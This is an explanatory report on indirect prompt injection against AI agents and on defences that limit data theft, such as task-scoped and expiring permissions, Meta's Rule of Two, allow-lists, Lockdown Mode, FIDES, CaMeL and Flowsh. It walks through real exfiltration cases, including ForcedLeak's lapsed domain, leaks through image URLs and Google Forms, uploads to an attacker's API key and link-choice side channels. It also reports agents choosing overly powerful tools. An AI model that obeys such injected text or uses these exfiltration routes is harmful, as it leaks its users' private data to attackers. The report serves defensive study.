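### Have real attackers stolen data this way?

Real attackers are trying indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents.

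Both reports are evidence only of attempts. Hidden text on a website shows that somebody wanted an agent to pay, but it doesn't show whether any agent did. The people behind the websites also wanted money, which an agent can send without reading any private files.

There is much less evidence of confirmed data theft. Published accounts of the flaws in Rovo, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Codex and Agentforce describe demonstrations by researchers, and none reports that a real attacker used them. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach from prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. An average has to be calculated from real cases, so some companies apparently do blame breaches on prompt injection. But the cost figure doesn't show whether the instructions came from an outsider's text or from the person using the system, or what data the attacker took.

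The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. In *Silent Egress*, the user saw a normal answer in 95 percent of the successful attacks, and in the demonstration against Rovo, the chat showed no sign of the theft. A company that does not record its agents' network requests may have no way to detect a theft when it happens. It could discover that passwords were stolen when somebody uses them, but might never trace the theft back to an agent.

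### Does a wider reach lead to a larger theft?

A direct test would vary only the data the agent can reach. The studies by Lan, Yang and Zhang and their colleagues do not do this. In *Silent Egress*, the agent always had the same kind of secret in its context, and the ChatGPT demonstration involved one birthday. *LeakDojo* used four document collections, but they differ in subject and style as well as size, so any of these could explain a difference in leakage.

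OMNI-LEAK comes closest to answering this question, because each successful attack took every social security number in the database, however many it held. That suggests attackers steal more when the agent can reach more data. But all the numbers were in one table, which the agent could read with one query. To steal 25,000 separate files and messages, an attacker needs the agent to find and send them over many steps, any of which could fail.

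What the agent can reach still limits what an attacker can take, but these studies do not show how the typical loss changes as that limit rises. It might rise in proportion to the number of files, or level off once the agent's context is full or the outlet can carry no more. It might also jump when one added file contains a password.

More access could also raise the attack success rate. Connecting a mailbox gives an agent private messages to leak, but it also lets strangers send text to the model. An experiment that added a mailbox would have to separate the effect of the extra data from that of the extra injection point.

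A suitable experiment could compare three versions of Maya's assistant that can reach 200, 25,000 and 75,000 items, keeping the model, user request, injection and outlet the same. The researchers would fill the files with invented records, label each one by sensitivity in advance, and count which ones arrived at the attacker's server. They would need many runs with several different attacks, since *LeakDojo* shows how misleading a single attack can be. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method, based on a study of 14 models, that adapts the attacks and isolates individual variables, which could include the size of the reachable set.

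Without such results, a company has little basis for predicting how much data a typical attack would steal. Halving an agent's access might halve the expected loss or barely change it, depending on whether the removed half contains what an attacker wants. An administrator would do better to remove the most sensitive data and any working credentials first than to aim for fewer files.

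## How far can an agent's reach be narrowed before it stops being useful?

Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a program or person should have only the access needed to complete the job. In the invented company, Maya's assistant can reach 75,000 items for a job that involves 200 files, so it can reach 74,800 more than the principle allows.

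The principle is hard to apply to agents because people may not know what a job needs until the work has begun. A payroll program reads the same few tables every month, so an administrator can list them in advance. But suppose Maya asks her assistant why the company paid a supplier late. The assistant might need an email mentioned in the invoice, then a contract mentioned in the email, then a form mentioned in the contract and stored in another department's folder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, and that this flexibility tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the outset.

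Agents also tend to use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an overly powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. Training can reduce this. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Tu and Tu trained a small model to use only the authority a task required, and the share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64 to 98 percent. But such training doesn't shrink the reachable set, because an injection may still make the model use a permission it normally doesn't use.

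### What each measure would remove

The table applies seven measures to Maya's assistant, one at a time. All the figures are invented. Of her 20,000 messages, 4,000 came from outside the company. Of her 5,000 files, she can open 3,000 only because colleagues shared them too widely, and another 500 carry a "Confidential" label. The setup guide with the database password is in an archive folder of 300 files, all among the 3,000 overshared ones. No other item contains a working password. The 200 project files are not in the overshared, confidential or archived groups.

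| Measure | What it removes | What the assistant can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 75,000 |
| Exclude the archive folder | 300 files and 50,000 customer records | 24,700 |
| Correct the sharing mistakes | 3,000 files and 50,000 customer records | 22,000 |
| Hide labelled files from the assistant | 500 files | 74,500 |
| Hide outside email from the assistant | 4,000 messages | 71,000 |
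| Read outside email in a separate session | Everything else, during that session | 4,000 |
| Allow only the project folder for this task | Everything else | 200 |
| Ask Maya before opening anything outside the project | Everything else, until she agrees | 200, or 50,500 if she approves the archive |

Excluding 300 old files reduces the agent's reach far more than hiding 4,000 emails, because one of those files contains the password. But the 500 labelled files may be the ones whose theft would hurt the company most, and hiding outside email blocks the easiest way for a stranger to inject a prompt.

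### Folders, labels and outside email

Excluding a folder works only if every tool respects the exclusion, and in Google's Antigravity not every tool did so for secret files. A stronger method is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files it may use. Willison (2026) quotes advice to run unattended coding agents this way and to keep home folders, login keys and cloud credentials out of the sandbox.

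An agent's work sometimes depends on files it shouldn't see. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) discusses how to hide part of a research program's code from a coding agent while still letting the compiler use it. The agent can then test its changes against the whole program, although the compiler's error messages might quote some of the hidden code.

Correcting sharing mistakes makes the assistant only slightly less useful, because Maya never needed the files shared by mistake. It also protects those files from curious colleagues. But somebody has to check the 3,000 files and decide which ones she has a reason to open.

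Microsoft offers two of the other measures in the table. Its data loss prevention policies can exclude labelled files and emails from Copilot, as well as emails from outside the company, according to a July notice (Microsoft, 2026). Excluding outside email would have blocked the route that EchoLeak took into Copilot. It would also stop Copilot from summarising a customer's complaint or a supplier's offer, which many people would consider a large part of its job.

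The notice announced a standard message that tells users when a policy has restricted some content. Without it, Maya might think an incomplete answer was complete. The notice lists no similar rule for documents or calendar invitations from outsiders, and both can carry injections. Such rules can also fail. Earlier in 2026, a bug made Copilot ignore the labels on some emails.

### Permissions for a single task

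A system can also choose permissions separately for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on tasks from an invented company with six departments. The 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, each had a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3, with the weights totaling 31. A small language model read each task's description and predicted which permissions the task needed.

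Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9 percent of the weighted access. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4 percent, but 23 of the 100 test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. The 84.4 percent includes those mistaken removals. Noyan had decided in advance that fewer than 10 percent of tasks should lose a necessary permission, and no version met that standard.

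Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a necessary permission in 11 percent of the tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent. The small model's rates in a comparable setting were 21 and 23 percent. A company would choose Haiku to reduce interruptions or the small model to reduce the risk of theft.

Models can also grant both too little and too much access on the same kind of task. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested models on writing file permissions for 120 terminal tasks. They often left out access the task required and granted access to sensitive files it didn't require. With more reasoning time, each model made its own kind of error more consistently. Results were better when the model imagined carrying out the task, listed everything it might need, and then checked each entry separately.

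*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that sets an agent's permissions before the agent reads any file. CapScope gives a language model the user's request and the names of the project's files, and the model predicts which files and commands the job will require. CapScope then fixes those permissions, so instructions hidden in a file the agent later reads cannot change them. If the agent delegates part of the job to a second agent, the second agent gets only the permissions for that part.

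CapScope caused little loss of useful work in tests on five programming tasks. The agent completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under three looser arrangements. The attacker's action ran in 3 of 75 attempts, compared with 33 to 47. These results are better evidence that CapScope protects against sabotage than that it protects against theft, because the agent could still use search commands to read files outside its limits. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope does not keep data confidential.

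*Progent* (2025) has a language model write rules for each task and update them as the work proceeds. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. But the agent could use non-sensitive read-only tools freely in the test, so the data it could reach may have shrunk very little.

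In a more recent system, *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), people write the rules, and the agent gets a short-lived permission for each tool call. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. No attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded in two benchmarks, and for every model tested, the share of users' tasks completed under attack stayed within 4.2 percentage points of the unprotected agent's. A company would have to write rules for its own tools, and the system would enforce any mistakes in them.

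AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score whenever it refuses one of the agent's requests. With the default settings, three refusals in a row take the score from 0.8 to 0.274, and the agent loses all its permissions. An attacker therefore gets few chances to look for gaps, but an honest agent can also lose its permissions if it repeatedly guesses wrongly about what Maya's invoice question requires.

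### Permissions that are too broad to divide

A system can grant only the permissions that a service offers, and these often cover a lot of data. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account without knowing the password. The app requests one or more scopes, each allowing a group of operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest sets that would support their advertised functions. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested access to 50 operations when 32 were enough, and the extra ones included changing and deleting mail.

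Removing those extra operations would prevent some damage but might not protect any messages from theft. If the scope for reading mail covers the whole mailbox, Maya's assistant can read all 20,000 messages with or without permission to delete them. *OAuthHub* (2026) found a similar problem with Google's scopes, which are so broad that apps have to fetch more data than they need and filter it afterwards. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes authorising the exact operation that a task implies, such as sending $100 to Bob, instead of money transfers in general. That works when the request specifies the operation, but a question about a late payment doesn't specify which files contain the answer.

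There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an assistant can find a meeting's location by reading either all of Maya's calendar or all of her mail. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which data is more important to protect. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines such cases and points out that MiniScope uses a cost formula to pick one set and doesn't discuss whether another would be equally good.

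### Permissions that expire

An agent that has finished with a permission may still hold it when an injection arrives. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure unnecessary access by counting, at each step of a task, the permissions the agent holds but doesn't need for that step:

$$\mathrm{CSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| A_t \setminus P_t^{*} \right|$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $A_t$ is the set of permissions the agent could use at step $t$, and $P_t^{*}$ is the set that step requires. Suppose a task has three steps, each needing a different permission. An agent that holds all three throughout has two unnecessary permissions at each step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

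| When the agent holds each permission | Three-step example | Average over 12 test workflows |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the task to the end | 6 | 26 |
| From its first use to the end | 3 | 13 |
| Only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 |

When the agent had every permission available in its area of work, such as storage or communication, its average was 117. Limiting permissions to the task therefore removed most of the excess. Granting each permission only at its first use removed half of what remained, and letting permissions expire removed the other half.

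Yu and colleagues also tested an injection on a small model doing a simulated email task. After the agent had sent an approved email, it received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outsider. The agent did so in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It finished the user's task in every run. The researchers had told the system exactly which permission each step needed, so the result shows the best that expiry could achieve. Expiry also doesn't remove text from the context, so anything the agent has already read stays within an attacker's reach until the session ends.

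### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google announced Agent Origin Sets for its Chrome browser on 8 December 2025. An origin is roughly a website's address. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin reading a page from another, so a malicious site can't read a bank account open in the next tab. An agent that works across several sites can undo this protection by carrying text between them.

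Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists that Chrome would keep for each session:

- read-only origins, whose content the agent may read;
- read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

The planning model proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides whether each is relevant to the user's task. The gating function doesn't see web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Web pages often include frames, which are sections loaded from other sites. If a frame's origin is on neither list, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model.

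Suppose Maya asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site would be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. Instructions hidden in a comment under the recipe might make the agent add the wrong things to the basket. They could also make it propose opening her mail, but the gating function should refuse because mail has nothing to do with the recipe. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list, which includes banks.

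The lists help less when private data and an attacker's text share an origin. Maya's webmail is one site with 20,000 messages, 4,000 of them from outsiders. If she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, that site has to be on a list, and the origin limit can't separate the morning's messages from the rest.

Chrome's first version was also simpler than the full design. Parker writes that it tracked only the read-writable origins, because Google needed to see how the restrictions affected people's tasks. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). In their attack, a malicious page contains a frame from a sensitive site. When the user asks for a summary, an injection makes the agent include the frame's text and type it into a form that sends it to the attacker.

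Researchers carried out the whole theft on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for it, so their protection depended on the model ignoring the injection. Chrome's result is what one would expect without a read-only list. The attack also requires the sensitive site to let other pages display it in a frame. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and had stronger security, but those agents could do less.

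### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a file or a booking. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because an agent that deletes records has the third property even if it sends no data out. An agent that needs all three must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

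Meta's examples show how an agent might be restricted. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the customer's private details, so it can't visit web addresses it has composed itself or book anything without confirmation. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely, but only in a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent can change a company's live systems, but it can read only material from trusted authors.

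An agent could also research a subject on the web, then turn off external communication before opening internal files in the same session. Any injection from the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send out what it reads in those files. The switch has to block every way of sending data out, including images in the agent's answers, and it has to last for the rest of the session.

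The separate session in Maya's table applies this rule. An injection in outside email can reach 4,000 messages, but the session with her files reads no outside email. She might need both, however, to answer a supplier's question about a contract. If the mail session writes a summary for the file session, the summary can carry the injection. In OMNI-LEAK, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased an injection and passed it to a stronger model. A memory that both sessions use creates the same risk. Sharing only an invoice number would be safer, but the assistant would have much less information about what the supplier wanted.

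In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected to the "safe" label that Meta's diagram gave to the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state. An agent with those two properties can do harm without any private data. For instance, if an agent answers comments on a company's public page, an injection could make it post links to a scam. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

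An agent with only untrusted input and private data can also cause damage. An injected email could make an assistant give Maya false bank details for a supplier, and she might then pay the attacker herself. Meta says the rule is meant to avoid the "highest impact consequences", and lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the lesser ones that remain. Meta also calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, which still matters for preventing theft because the rule doesn't limit how much data an agent can reach. An assistant that needs approval to send email could follow the rule and still have access to all 75,000 items, and one careless approval could send some of them to an attacker.

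### How often can an agent ask?

If people have to approve too many requests, they may stop reading them, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Meta notes that its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Zhu and colleagues describe the same conflict between protection and interruption in existing products. An agent that asks before every tool call interrupts constantly, while a connector that asks only once, during setup, gives little protection afterwards.

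The MiniScope paper simulated three months of requests to an agent connected to Gmail. With MiniScope, between 18 and 60 percent of requests led to a permission question, depending on how cautious the user was. A user who always chose "Always allow" saw no more questions after the first few requests, but by then the agent had every permission it had asked for. Because the users were simulated, the test did not measure how carefully real people would read the questions.

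Users have less to review if an agent needs their approval only to gain more access. In the tests of *Progent*, 6 percent of the changes to an agent's rules would have widened its permissions, and the system applied the rest automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every request for wider permissions, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. A busy office worker may review requests less thoroughly than a reviewer in an experiment.

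When the system asks for permission, it also has to tell the user what is at stake. "May I open the archive folder?" sounds harmless, and Maya has no reason to think of a database password. If she agrees, the assistant gets access to 300 old files and, through the password, to 50,000 customer records. The system can warn her that the folder contains a password only if somebody has already searched it for credentials.

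### What stricter limits cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much work coding agents still complete as restrictions tighten in *Permission Denied*. They gave 12 agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under stricter rules. The strictest rules allowed connections only to approved sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. These rules restrict what an agent can change and contact more than what it can read, so the results show how tighter security in general affects the amount of work agents complete.

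Every agent completed fewer tasks under the strictest rules, and every agent cost more to run:

| Agent's model | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 percentage points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 percentage points | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks but had by far the largest increase in cost. A company that chose its model by testing without restrictions could therefore choose poorly for a restricted system.

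Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade. For the other 82, the researchers confirmed that a permitted solution existed, but agents often ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one only when an action failed. Agents might complete some of the failed tasks if developers described the restrictions at the start.

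## If an agent must read secrets, can they be kept from leaving?

Some tasks require an agent to read both a stranger's text and private data. Suppose a recruiter emails Ines, the finance director at Maya's company, and asks what a senior engineer could earn there. To draft a reply, her AI assistant has to read both the email and the salary file. It couldn't do the task without access to both, so the company has to control what the assistant sends out. The simplest way is to block the channels it could use to send data.

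### Lists of allowed addresses

Several products block requests from the agent or its chat window to any address that isn't on an approved list. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list because an approved service forwarded the stolen data. Lists have also failed because a company let an approved domain expire, or because an approved service stored data for anyone.

Noma Security used a lapsed domain in a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, which it named ForcedLeak. Like SalesBleed a year later, the attack began with an injection in a Web-to-Lead form. The injection mixed harmless questions, such as what colour red and yellow make, with a request for other leads' email addresses. When an employee asked about the lead, Agentforce put those email addresses into an image's URL. As Willison explains, Salesforce's list of allowed domains should have stopped the image from loading, but it still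 included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered that domain and found the data in their server logs. The domain cost $5, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and began limiting agents' output to trusted addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). The limit took effect on 8 September, according to a timeline in ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Still, SalesBleed later got past a Salesforce safeguard against unapproved links.

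An allowed domain can also be dangerous while its rightful owner still controls it. The email app Superhuman allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Docs. Google Forms uses the same domain, so an attacker could collect data with a pre-filled form, as in the later attack on OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) describes an email with injected instructions that made the app's assistant send the user's mail to such a form through an image address.

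The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and did not need to open the attacker's email. One response from the assistant leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40. Superhuman received the report on a Friday night in December 2025, turned off the affected features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, runs commands in an isolated virtual computer that can contact very few addresses. One is Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a document with a hidden injection that contained the attacker's API key. Cowork followed the injection and uploaded the user's largest available file through that API to the attacker's Anthropic account, without asking the user for approval. The demonstration used Claude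 Haiku, a smaller model, but the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records this way in a different scenario.

PromptArmor published its findings two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, but the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the same weakness in Claude's chat service. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he notes that Anthropic's API was the first entry on the default list of allowed addresses. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual computer, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. The security firm Oasis used the same route in another attack on Claude, and Anthropic was still working on it when VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* appeared.

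These lists controlled which company's servers received the data, but the attacker needed only an account or a form on those servers. Anthropic could narrow its entry by letting Cowork contact the API only with the user's own key. Superhuman could not do the same for Google Forms, which accepts answers from people who have no account with the form's owner, so it would have to allow particular pages instead of the whole domain. A longer and more precise list is safer, but somebody has to maintain it, and each missing entry blocks some legitimate work.

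### Addresses the agent did not write

Anthropic also restricts Claude's web tool to addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. A program outside the model enforces this rule, so an injection cannot bypass it by persuading the model. If an attacker tells Claude to add private text to the end of an address, the new address matches none on record, and the tool will not open it.

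Until July 2026, the tool also opened links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker could therefore prepare a set of links in advance and learn information from which ones Claude opened. Ayush Paul used this exception for the theft from Claude's memory described earlier. Claude did not compose any of the addresses, but each link it opened revealed one letter of the user's name, home city or employer.

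The amount of data that leaves this way is easy to calculate. If 26 letters are equally likely, each choice carries

$$\log_2 26 \approx 4.7 \text{ bits,}$$

and four choices distinguish $26^4$, or 456,976, possible names. The method is slow for documents but quick enough for a name or a short password.

According to Willison (2026), Paul's site showed its malicious pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked it would probably have noticed nothing. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Without the exception, Claude can still choose which search result to open. If an attacker owned eight of the results, Claude's choice among them could reveal 3 bits. That is much less than before, and the attacker would have to get all eight pages into the results.

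Willison noted in September 2025 that, in the version of the tool Anthropic offers to developers, any address in a user message counted as one the user had provided. But many programs paste outside text, such as an incoming email, into that message, so a link in a stranger's email would pass the check.

### Turning outlets off

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode closes many of ChatGPT's outlets. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of contacting live sites. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that no live browsing request leaves the company's network. Someone running a site like Paul's would therefore learn nothing from the pages ChatGPT chose to read. The mode also restricts images in answers, which would block the outlet used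 in ForcedLeak and in the theft from Superhuman.

Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less capable. It turns off agent mode and deep research, ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis, and search results may be out of date. OpenAI says most users do not need it and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. Willison (2026) thought the design looked "really good".

Lockdown Mode still leaves several ways for data to get out. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, it does not change network access in Codex or turn off ChatGPT's memory. In company-managed workspaces, it also leaves connected apps running unless an administrator removes them. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker could not see the result, which would rule out replies to a public support ticket, for example. An injection can still make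 ChatGPT give a wrong answer, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leave.

Codex's own network settings can restrict which sites it contacts and which types of request it sends. Allowing only requests that fetch pages would not be enough to keep secrets from leaving, because the attacks on Rovo and Claude sent data in the address of a page.

A setting like Lockdown Mode applies the same restrictions to every chat, whether or not it involves sensitive data. A more selective system would block an outgoing channel only after the agent had read something that should not be sent through it.

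### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control does this by labelling data by secrecy and trust, and blocking actions that would send it where its label forbids. Dorothy Denning published the standard mathematical model in 1976. Each label here has two parts. The first records whether the data comes only from trusted sources, and the second lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the system joins their labels:

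$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (t_1 \wedge t_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

Here $t$ is true if the data is trusted, and $R$ is the set of people permitted to read it. When two pieces of data are combined, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both may read it.

Suppose Ines's assistant is working on the recruiter's question. The recruiter and Ines are allowed to read the email. Ines and Ravi, the head of human resources, are allowed to read the salary file.

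| What the assistant does | Is the whole context trusted? | Who may read all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receives Ines's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Reads the recruiter's email | No | Ines and the recruiter |
| Reads the salary file | No | Ines |

The email contains an injection, and the model generates a call to the email tool that would send the salaries to an outside address. Before running the call, the system checks whether the recipient is permitted to read the salaries. Only Ines is, so the system blocks the call. This check doesn't depend on recognising the injection or judging the wording of the message.

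The trust label shows whether untrusted text could have influenced an action, which an access-control list does not. Suppose Ines asks the assistant to send the salary file to the company's outside auditor, and the assistant has not read any email. The auditor is not on the file's list of readers, but the context contains only trusted text, so no stranger influenced the decision. A policy can allow the assistant to send the file in this case, as Ines's own choice, but refuse the same action after the assistant has read the recruiter's email.

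The same calculation can block useful work. The assistant could not send its findings to Ravi, because he was not a recipient of the recruiter's email, and it could not send the recruiter a pay range unless Ines approved the message. A practical system has to keep labels from spreading further than necessary.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, limits this spread by keeping untrusted text away from the main model, which chooses the agent's actions. It stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If Ines asks the agent to send her three latest emails to Maya, the main model can choose the right tools without reading the emails. The program inserts the text when it sends the message.

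Other tasks depend on what the text means. For these, FIDES uses a second model that can read the text but has no tools, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. The second model can write a summary, which goes into another variable, or answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes or no can't contain an attacker's instructions, so a policy may let the main model see the answer and act on it.

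Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 user tasks in four settings. The table shows the share of tasks each design completed when not under attack, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test. The researchers removed cases that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful attacks.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
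|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

In the paper's headline result, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of a basic agent with the same checks. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84 percent of tasks, the basic agent with checks 42 percent and FIDES 50 percent. Protection with FIDES therefore lowered the completion rate by about 34 percentage points with this model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones should handle the variables better.

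Better models won't recover every lost task, though. Some of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. The checks exist to stop untrusted text from causing a payment, so FIDES fails these tasks by design.

The checks also matter more than the variables. With the checks turned off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because the main model could open a variable and read the attacker's text. The checks protect only actions, so an injection could still make the second model write a false or empty summary.

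### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the main model plan the whole task before the agent reads any outside data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the process:

1. The main model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs it, calls the tools and stores their results as variables.
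3. A second model without tools processes any untrusted text, for example by summarising an email.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

An injection can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step. If Ines's request leads to a program that reads the email, looks up a pay range and saves a draft, nothing in the email can make the agent contact another address. However, CaMeL's main model has to foresee what the job might need, which is hard for a question like why the company paid a supplier late. FIDES decides one step at a time, so it can react to trusted results as they arrive.

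The fixed program does not protect data by itself. Suppose Ines asks the assistant to send a report to the address given in an email. Sending the report is part of the plan, but the attacker supplies the address. Only the policy check in step 4 can stop the report from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than methods that mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request or remove unneeded tools, with a comparatively small loss in completed tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lighter defences. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python make it hard to prove where data can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local", meaning they do not easily express rules about the order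 of events over a whole task.

### When protected agents work together

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

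The database agent and the coordinator both handled the injection as untrusted data, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the notification agent. That agent treated all of the instructions as its user's request, so its main model treated the injection as trusted and added an email to the attacker.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with the extra protection, though the drop was small for the strongest models. All the agents ran without policies on where data may go, so these figures measure only how well the designs kept attackers from changing the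 plan.

Protecting the agents separately did stop the theft in OMNI-LEAK. That attack needed the database agent to make an extra query for social security numbers, and a CaMeL agent cannot add a query after reading the injection. The attack failed in all five trials, and the agents still answered harmless questions correctly.

### Flowsh: labels for a terminal

An agent that can type commands is harder to protect, because nobody can reliably predict which files a command will open. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft prototype from November 2026 that records which files each command opens and which sites it contacts as it runs, then combines their labels. The prototype holds back file changes until the command ends, then checks them before applying them. It checks network requests before sending them, because it cannot recall data once a server has received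 it.

Flowsh also stores a label with each file. If an injection makes the agent copy salaries into a harmless-looking note, the note keeps the salary file's restrictions in later sessions. *SPA* (2026) also applies information-flow control to agents that persist across several requests.

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each, and on 19 attacks. As a worst case, they assumed that once the attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. They tested each arrangement once with a person approving any action that might be unsafe and once with nobody to ask.

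| Arrangement | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| List of common sites, key settings files protected | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Very few sites, no changes to files | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

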